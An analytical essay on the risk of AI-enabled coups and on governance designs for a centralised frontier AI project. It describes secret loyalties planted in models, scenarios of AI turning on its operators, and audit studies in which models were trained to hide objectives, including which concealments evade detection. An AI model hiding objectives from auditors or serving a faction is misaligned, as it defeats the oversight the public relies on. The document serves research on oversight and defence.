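Supporters of a central facility base their case on the claim that frontier AI will decide which countries are powerful. But AI that can defeat a foreign army can probably defeat a domestic opponent too, so the stronger the case for building the facility, the greater the reward for capturing it. Supporters who expect AI to be merely very useful avoid this problem, but their case for building the facility is much less urgent.

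Amadori and colleagues spend only a paragraph on snap coups and cite Forethought in support, so their paper adds a consequence to the argument but no separate evidence. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the operators can control a superintelligence. If they cannot, a coup leader might win briefly and then lose power to the AI.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a small group in charge of the most powerful AI is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and another in which only a few people keep control of it.

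The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a large lead in AI. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that its newest model may be working against its makers. The White House, also worried that the company is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after employees protest. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

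A month later the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five rival companies' AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project. *AI 2027* calls this soft nationalisation, meaning government control grows while the companies stay in private hands. Command over frontier AI ends up as concentrated as it would be in a central facility, though OpenBrain never fully becomes one.

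The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The document that sets out how the AI should behave doesn't make clear whose orders it should follow, though it seems to place company leaders at the top. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. Scruples hold some of them back, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be harder to hide in the newest model, because it reasons in readable English.

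To restrain one another, the members then agree that any change to the AI's instructions needs the full committee's approval, and that every member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI. During the 2028 election they give both major parties equal use of the AI, partly out of idealism and partly out of fear that someone would tell the press if they did not. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the vice-president answers that Congress would be too slow, and later wins the election.

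The authors do not think this arrangement could last. They write that the committee would eventually have to hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members, and they find both outcomes plausible. Their summary calls the episode a "committee takeover", even though in this version the committee's use of its power is largely good for the world.

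The story has more people at the top than Project Prometheus, and a better result. Shared records and joint approval are the useful differences, because they take away the private adviser and the unilateral order that Reeves relied on. But these rules protect committee members from each other more than they protect the public, since nothing in them would stop the members if they all agreed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as a forecast, not a recommendation, and say they do not endorse many of the choices in it. The story does not independently confirm the Oxford report, because Kokotajlo was one of its reviewers. Both works show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they give little help in judging how likely it is. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson discussed an estimate of about 10% for the likelihood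 of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so this figure can only be an informed guess.

### How far AI has come since April 2025

One objection is that the scenarios assume AI that does not exist, as Forethought acknowledges. All three risk factors need AI far more capable than any in April 2025, able to beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Singular and secret loyalties also matter most once governments and armies have widely deployed such AI, in robots as well as in offices. Forethought replied that many researchers and industry leaders thought this level of AI plausible within five or ten years, and that safeguards would take time to prepare.

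Part of the gap has closed since then. By late 2026 AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so it is easier to imagine a project that needs few human researchers. AI has also become much better at hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 essay on the EA Forum, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, in every major operating system and browser. It argues that with such a model, a group would need fewer people to cause serious political disruption.

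The essay goes further and treats the hacking of military AI as close to a near-term threat, which seems premature. Mythos brought the necessary hacking ability closer, but Forethought's version of this danger also requires armies that have already deployed fully autonomous weapons on a large scale, and in late 2026 armies still depend on human soldiers.

Progress in politics and strategy is harder to judge. Recalling from memory, Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that two studies had surprised him by placing AI near the top percentile of humans at persuasion. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, because a developer can check immediately whether a program runs but may wait years to learn whether a political plan worked.

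The essay is more convincing about access. Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing so that companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The essay calls this responsible, but objects that one private company was deciding who could defend themselves, without agreed rules or democratic accountability. It also argues that a group planning a coup would try to pressure, recruit from or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the best AI. A central facility would give such a group a single target, whereas with several frontier companies it would have to choose among targets whose advantages might not last.

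*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year. In its new scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. Close competition makes exclusive access less likely to last, which weakens the forecast by some of these writers that one company will pull far ahead. It also means that a government merging the leading companies would create a concentration of power that the market has so far not produced.

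Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan to slow the AI race. The plan favours gradual development by several companies in several countries under an international deal, rather than a single project, and lists concentrated power among the problems that a slower pace could ease.

### Whether leaders would want to seize power

An opportunity to seize power matters only if someone wants to take it. People who run AI companies and governments may not, because they already have wealth and status and could lose everything in a failed coup. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, added that a leader who made an AI system secretly loyal would know that it could hide its aims, and should wonder whether it was hiding them from the leader too.

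Davidson conceded that this gives some hope, at least where leaders take the danger of disobedient AI seriously. But he was not persuaded that it would stop them, because he expects companies to deploy their systems widely despite any doubts. On motive, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them, and that democracy has been more the exception than the rule.

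The historical reply is weaker for the countries most likely to build a central facility. Davidson himself says mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups, and he worries more about executive coups. He considers the risk of an executive coup very large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the leader has completed much of the process before AI arrives.

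Forethought has a better answer, which does not depend on anyone wanting power at the start. A president may want military AI to obey promptly, and a director may want research assistants that do not argue, both for ordinary reasons. Once such systems are in place, seizing power becomes easy, and the motive can come later, from a crisis or a new officeholder. Forethought expects many would-be plotters to act only if they find an opening. The design of the facility therefore matters more than the character of the first person to run it.

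### Fear of a rival's coup

People may also seize power because they expect someone else to. Filan suggested that a head of state would spread loyal AI through the government partly to prevent coups by others. Davidson agreed that this could happen if a coup by a company looked plausible, but he had thought of the main motive as the wish to centralise power.

Forethought's own scenario suggests that fear deserves more weight as a motive. Reeves makes the AI secretly loyal because he is afraid of what the Pentagon will do with it, and he moves against the president to prevent a wider war. In *AI 2027* the government tightens its control over OpenBrain partly because it fears the company's power. Fear plays the same role outside fiction, where Aschenbrenner's warning about a chief executive with too much power is an argument for putting the state in charge. A president who wants loyal allies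 supervising the models can use warnings about AI-enabled coups in the same way, as can a director who wants to keep the president out.

The report's general answer is that powerful people share an interest in preventing any coup, because none of them knows who will be able to carry one out. If they agree on rules early, they can hold each other to them. Fear can help, as it does in the fictional committee, whose members accept shared records because they distrust one another. But the argument works only while the uncertainty lasts. Before a facility exists, a president, a defence minister and a company executive might all accept limits on whoever ends up running it. Once one of them has the job, that person has less to gain from the bargain, and the others have more reason to act first.

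## The case for a central project with divided authority

If officials will accept limits only before they know who will run the facility, someone has to design those limits early. Several writers have tried, and some expect governments to centralise frontier AI whether or not it is wise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, predicts that if a private company reaches AGI first, its government will step in and hastily set up a state-led project. Harris and Harris think that any American decision to start a national project would come abruptly and leave the government wishing it had had more time to plan.

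Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed plan in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable, and asks only how to reduce the damage if it happens. She also points out that an American president might not need to nationalise anything. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies, and using that power might leave private companies without enough compute to train frontier models. Whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts is contested.

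### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and proposes seven features for a project under direct government control:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
2. Staff and leaders can both stop training in an emergency.
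3. A board with binding powers approves or forbids the riskiest steps.
4. An audit team checks that the project follows its own rules, while a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises, including an attempt to seize power from inside the project.
6. A research group outside the secure project develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
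7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems can have and how far they can speed up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed most of these measures to stop the project from losing control of its AI, and her paper doesn't cover the wider problem of concentrated power. Several would also hinder a faction. For example, a limit on automated research would have made it harder for Nathan Reeves, the director of Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus, to replace his researchers with obedient machines. She proposes the limit so that people can keep up with the research. She estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, reviewers might need to work at least 30 times as many hours.

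### A board with binding powers

Under this plan, Congress would pass a law giving the board power over decisions to train a large model beyond a new compute threshold and to use a finished model inside the project for certain kinds of research. The board would consist of civilian technical experts with the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors on site.

The technical teams might have to seek the board's approval four times for each model: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model in their own work, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the step. A simple majority would be enough for decisions the board could easily reverse, such as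 a change to reporting rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so for binding powers she looks to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set the rules for civilian reactors.

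In the imagined facility, such a board would end the project director's sole control over training, but it would do less to limit the head of government. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, because a board that also decided how to use the AI would hold too much power. But a model that obeys the head of government perfectly could look very safe technically. She says the board could set a threshold for the risk of concentrated power. It might enforce one by requiring every safety case to specify who can give the model orders. She describes how members would be appointed but not who could dismiss them, which matters just as much.

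### Dissent and emergency stops

The engineers would usually be the first to notice a problem. Dissent channels at some American agencies only ensure that leaders hear an objection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve the objection, like the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews the case. Ideally, the panel members understand the subject and come from outside the objector's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector can appeal the result.

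Anonymity is important because fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using dissent channels. The law may not protect them well. Nobody has tested whether American whistleblower statutes cover these channels. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts dispute the technology's risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

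A panel of internal auditors could settle a technical dispute about a training run. It would be much less able to handle an engineer's report that the director had ordered a secret loyalty trained into the model, since the director might outrank everyone on the panel. The engineer would need someone outside the project to report to. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. American inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take disclosures from whistleblowers.

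Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that has carried critical intelligence to American leaders since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, it also delivered each message to every recipient at once, which would make it harder for a security chief to withhold bad news. However, only the National Security Agency could transmit the messages. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the agency could run the new system too, but that would let it block warnings about itself.

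Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any technical employee could halt a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model while on duty so that it had no chance to manipulate them. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A longer halt would need approval from more and more senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. The president could also order a halt alone. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but without senior support they could stop the run for only about an hour.

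### Planning for an internal coup

Hastings-Woodhouse lists five crises that the government should plan for: a pause in the American project, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of model weights, and an internal coup. She wants the plans to be about as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. But her only comment on the coup is that the response may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

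A usable plan would have to specify who decides that a coup is under way, who can order the shutdown, and what happens if that person is part of the plot. Her suggestion that the planning office could sit in the defence department makes sense if the plotter is a project director like Reeves. But in the imagined facility, the site commander and the minister of defence are also possible plotters, so anyone following the plan might end up asking the plotters for help. The legislature and a second security service would at least need copies of the plan and some authority to act on it.

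### A nuclear-style chain of command

Harris and Harris concentrate on who may give the AI orders. They consulted specialists in nuclear deterrence, because nuclear command also has to combine security, quick decisions and democratic accountability. The specialists told them that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to launch, subject to extra checks, so the chain of command does not always start with the president. An AI project would also have to delegate some urgent decisions, for example during a cyber operation. Harris and Harris want the project to define those decisions narrowly and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters.

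They do not claim to know how to draw that line. Among the questions they leave to the project's designers are:

- How many people should independently approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major?
- Who should test whether people in the chain are acting under duress or foreign influence, and whether their communications are secure?
- What codes or keys should confirm an order to the model?
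- How can the project remove someone who is compromised, without creating a removal power that a faction could capture?

Shared keys suit nuclear weapons because the operator has few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to fire. A user can ask an AI model for almost anything. No group of officials could approve thousands of requests a day, so shared keys make most sense for rare decisions, such as changing the model's training, copying its weights or connecting it to weapons. Forethought suggests that research tasks using a lot of compute could also require more signatures, since they are more likely to produce a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect.

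Harris and Harris propose two simpler measures for everyday work. Nobody should be allowed to question a model alone once it becomes persuasive enough. Overseers should also talk to researchers directly and constantly, because people in both government and the AI companies complained that some companies' policy teams filter what officials hear. The second measure would help the minister in the imagined facility, who might otherwise rely on a daily summary from the security office.

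These checks slow the project down, and each extra person who knows about a major decision could leak it. Harris and Harris accept both drawbacks because they think a project could not repair its chain of command once it was corrupted.

### How many keys?

An illustrative calculation helps with their question about the number of signatures. Suppose that five officials each hold a key to the system that controls a model's training, and that each one joins a faction with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If any three keys are enough to give an order, the faction needs at least three of the five officials. The probability that it gets them is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five join:

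10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The faction therefore captures a three-key rule about 5.8% of the time. If two keys are enough, it succeeds about 26% of the time.

Requiring more keys causes more delay, because officials fall ill, travel and resign. If five officials hold keys and each is independently absent 10% of the time, a rule requiring all five keys fails about 41% of the time, while a rule requiring any three fails about 0.9% of the time. A faction can also withhold its keys to block a necessary order, such as one to retrain or shut down a corrupted model.

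| Keys needed, out of five | Faction can give the order | Faction can block the order | Absences block the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 41% |

The low figures in the second column depend on the officials being independent. Suppose instead that one superior appoints all five, that they do whatever the superior wants, and that a faction captures the superior with probability 0.2. The three-key rule then fails about 20% of the time, more than three times as often as before. A five-key rule fails just as often, so requiring more keys does not help.

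Real officials would fall somewhere between these two cases. In the imagined facility, the minister appoints the director and the head of government can dismiss the minister, so keys held by those three would offer much less protection than three independently held keys would. Senate confirmation and the limit on members from one party are meant to make a board's votes more independent, and they probably do more good than adding two seats would.

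### Forethought's conditions for centralising

For governments that centralise anyway, Forethought sets four conditions:

- The government centralises as little as it can. It prefers a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and lets several organisations sell access to the project's models.
- Several public bodies oversee the project, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries.
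- Formal rules require the AI to follow the law, forbid its use for the political gain of a person or party, and guarantee that several parties share its most advanced capabilities.
- Senior officials check one another, so that none of them can decide too much alone.

Forethought also applies the idea of shared keys to building the model. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code. As soon as training ended, the project would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies in several safe places. Regular checks would reveal later tampering, but not a secret loyalty that someone had planted during training. A designated team would try to break into the system and plant such a loyalty, to test all the defences together.

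Dissent channels become less useful as AI replaces the engineers who might use them. As a partial remedy, Forethought proposes configuring the models to alert several independent parties when someone asks them for help with a coup. This depends on the models behaving as intended, so it would work better against a plotter who had not yet altered them.

Somebody would also have to interpret the rules. A committee could do so, but Forethought warns that if AI systems always deferred to it, the committee could stage a coup. A supreme court does not have that power today, because soldiers would probably ignore it if it baselessly declared itself the government.

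### Owners outside the government

Independent keyholders are easier to find if the project has owners whom the head of government cannot dismiss. Forethought's research note considers a project run by a coalition of democratic countries. In its scenario, AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, and the first project to get there might gain enough of an advantage to become a de facto world government. If several governments shared control of that project and one became authoritarian, the others could oppose that government.

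Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted by country. Forethought rejects one vote per person because a country could gain power by increasing its population, which might become very easy if digital people could vote. It rejects one vote per country because about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would be bound to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

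The note leaves authoritarian states out of the coalition, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and they concern only what would become more desirable if a world government were a serious possibility.

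Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes using the stock market instead. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom expects rich and powerful shareholders in many countries to defend this arrangement because they would have money invested in it.

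He argues that a nationalised American project would shut out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American state project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92 on a rough estimate. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the gap between them is small.

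A few people could also control the company even if its shares were widely held. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1% of the company's shares, all with 1,000 votes each, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But the voting rules would decide who controlled the company, and the founders would probably help write them.

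The two proposals disagree about which institutions can be trusted with political power. Forethought objects that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for holding such power, and that a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Bostrom replies, in effect, that property law is older and sturdier than any body invented for AGI, that international organisations tend to be slow, and that staff from nearly 200 countries would make secrets hard to keep. His objections are stronger against a project run by the United Nations than against one run by a small coalition of allies.

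Votes and shares will not stop a host government that controls the guards and the power supply, so outside owners need something the host cannot simply take. Bostrom suggests placing data centers in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also mentions a mechanism that would let a set number of keyholders disable important hardware remotely. Forethought's coalition could include every country in the chip supply chain, which would give members supplies to withhold. Spreading data centers across countries conflicts with the security argument for one isolated site, because Harris and Harris's specialists thought the cables between sites were too easy to attack.

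In one version of Bostrom's model, the government helps a single company buy up its rivals, which would concentrate frontier AI about as much as a state facility would.

### Evidence from coups

No country has tried these arrangements on a frontier AI project. The closest statistical evidence comes from research on military coups. Many rulers protect themselves by "counterbalancing" the army with presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data on security forces in many countries over time, along with 16 case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

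De Bruin found that rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a plot, and less by making the plot harder to coordinate. The key calculation roughly relies on the second effect, because a faction has to recruit more people. If the same is true of an AI project as of De Bruin's soldiers, five keyholders with similar careers and the same patron will offer little protection, however many signatures the rules require. A keyholder from the legislature or an allied country has more reason to refuse, because their own institution would lose power in a takeover.

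However, De Bruin said in an interview about her later book (Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic How to Prevent Coups d’État*) that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts and can provoke them by creating resentment in the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports her finding that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, partly because of his own research.

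The comparison with AI has limits. Board members and auditors have no weapons, so a quarrel between them is less likely to turn into a war, but they also cannot fight back against a coup. More importantly, rulers create rival forces to protect themselves from coups by others. A presidential guard does not protect against the president, and could help the president carry out an executive coup. De Bruin's findings therefore support dividing power as protection against a site commander or a security chief, but they are little evidence that it would work against a head of government.

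### Evidence from audits

An audit would have to find any secret loyalty in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

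Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI auditors, which could start afresh each time. A single AI auditor working under realistic conditions found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, which supports Forethought's demand that auditors get both. The researchers had developed their auditors on the same game, so the results may be somewhat inflated.

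*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and tools that read the models' internals tended to do slightly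 worse. Whoever plants a loyalty also chooses the training method, so the 22% figure may be the better guide to a serious plot.

The auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

Two papers from later in 2026 have different implications. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with that of a reference group of models and studies the activity that the group doesn't explain. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. Their method found internal patterns linked to each objective, and suppressing these patterns made the behaviour disappear.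 But the researchers already knew which questions would bring out the behaviour, and an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would not have that knowledge.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors who could only question the models did much better when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that a model with a hidden loyalty would be harder to catch if it never wrote down whom it serves.

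Audits can find some hidden objectives, but a single audit should not be the only barrier. Even an unreliable audit could deter a plotter who does not know which tests to expect. An audit would find no hidden objective, however, if a head of government demanded obedience openly.

### When a leader removes the checks

A determined leader might remove the checks. The head of government in the imagined country could replace the board, cancel the auditors' clearances, or move the inspector's office into a friendly ministry. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power.

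It replies that nobody can remove certain safeguards alone, such as government oversight and terms of service enforced by software. Such terms work best when a private company runs the models and the state is its customer, because the company can refuse to change the software. If the state owns the compound and employs the engineers, the same government is on both sides of the contract. This is a good reason for Forethought's preference for partnerships, and it means a fully state-run facility would give up one of the hardest safeguards to remove.

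Legislative oversight would restrain a project director or a minister more than it would restrain a head of government whose party controls the legislature. Allied governments are harder to dismiss, but their objections have little effect unless they hold keys, chips or data centers that the project needs.

Forethought also argues that well-designed safeguards are difficult to remove. A leader who has to repeal a law, dismiss a board and expel allied inspectors cannot pass this off as routine administration, so gradual capture is harder to hide. People who noticed would still need the means and the will to resist.

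Safeguards might also deter plotters, if Forethought is right that many would act only if they saw a clear opportunity. De Bruin's research gives some reason to doubt this, since rival forces did not deter soldiers from attempting coups.

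## The view that states will gain control without a central facility

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to gather frontier AI into one project. Other analysts doubt that it will and expect soft nationalisation, in which governments gain control through tests, permits, contracts and pressure while the companies keep their owners and buildings.

The argument began in 2024 as a reply to Aschenbrenner. Frontier AI looked very different from the atomic research of the 1940s. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, and several of the companies involved were each worth over $1 trillion. Seizing them would hurt shareholders, provoke lawsuits and perhaps slow the research that Washington wanted to protect. A government can usually address a security concern with less disruption by demanding reports on large training runs, stationing inspectors inside a company, vetting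 staff or taking a seat on the board. It would add more of these measures as new concerns arose, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

The term "soft nationalisation" can cover too much. Governments license drugs and inspect power stations, and people don't usually call that nationalisation, so a reporting rule or a defence contract is weak evidence for the theory. Better evidence would be officials making decisions that a company would otherwise make, such as when to release a model and to whom.

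### Three stages before seizure

The Cairo Review divides the American path into three stages and treats seizure as a further step, which a government takes only if the first three fail or a crisis overtakes them.

| Stage | What the government gains | American examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of training runs, test results, large computer clusters and incidents | President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety-test results; early access to new models under President Trump's order of June 2026 |
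| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model and when a company may release it | The restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5; the limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority use of chips and power, secure facilities for selected models | The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos; the Energy Department's Genesis Mission |
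| Seizure | Ownership | None |

According to The Cairo Review, four kinds of event could push Washington towards the last step, a takeover. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, or officials might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand the power to override the supplier, or China might make a breakthrough. But a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. The Cairo Review thinks an arrangement like the defence industry's is more likely, with private firms accepting security clearances and giving the government priority in a crisis.

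The third stage includes secure facilities for selected models, so this path could still lead to something like a central facility. But the companies would own the models inside it, and other frontier models would remain elsewhere.

### Why Beijing steers its companies

China's government could seize an AI company more easily than the US government could, but it has less need to. It can steer companies through security reviews and the allocation of compute, as well as through licensing, procurement and party channels, according to The Cairo Review. Ownership would add little control and might harm the company. The leading developers rely on elite engineers, commercial customers, open research and intense competition. A nationalised developer that lost its best researchers, or spent its time reporting to officials, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

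The evidence for this comes partly from Chinese policy documents, which emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. They are a reasonable guide to policy in ordinary times, but less reliable for an emergency. The Cairo Review itself expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious political or safety incident, or if a war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, the first response would probably be tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions.

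A faction in Beijing would therefore gain more from controlling the steering channels than from controlling any one company. Those channels lead up to a small group of party leaders, so control in China may be much more concentrated than the number of companies suggests.

### Early access by invitation

The main US step towards visibility in 2026 was voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but it imposes no licensing or permit requirement. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

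The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments, with no single official in charge, 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide which models it should cover. The departments were the Treasury, the defence department (acting through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary.

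The administration finished the framework by the start of August and kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process productive.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable but objects that this one ran on informal pressure for its first eight weeks. Companies probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned about the secrecy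 because, it argues, nobody yet has a method of certifying a model as safe. It describes the framework as mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what is coming. A faction inside the government would want that knowledge too, and under a secret framework few outsiders could tell who was getting it.

### Who had authority over Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order without a licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter, which reached Anthropic on June 12, barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies this as the first time the government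 enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders could not examine the demonstration, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

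The legal authority was also uncertain. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, which fits a foreign employee who handles model weights but is a poor fit for an ordinary user, who never sees the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreigners. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible, but thought Congress would have to set proper standards if Washington wanted to switch models on and off.

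A lawsuit against the order followed on June 23. A week later, after talks between Anthropic's executives and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the department lifted the restrictions. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*), although Trump's own order did not require approval for any model.

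The dispute also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. In both cases officials decided who could use a private company's model, which is strong evidence for soft nationalisation. But the stages did not happen in order. The government blocked a model before it had a settled way of examining models, and it used a legal tool designed for other purposes.

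The Cairo Review expected the episode to produce clearer authority and mandatory reporting. By early December this had only partly happened, because the testing framework was voluntary and the main agreement with the companies was a pledge.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like a state AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one secure research platform. Harris and Harris had recommended that the same department supervise a national project.

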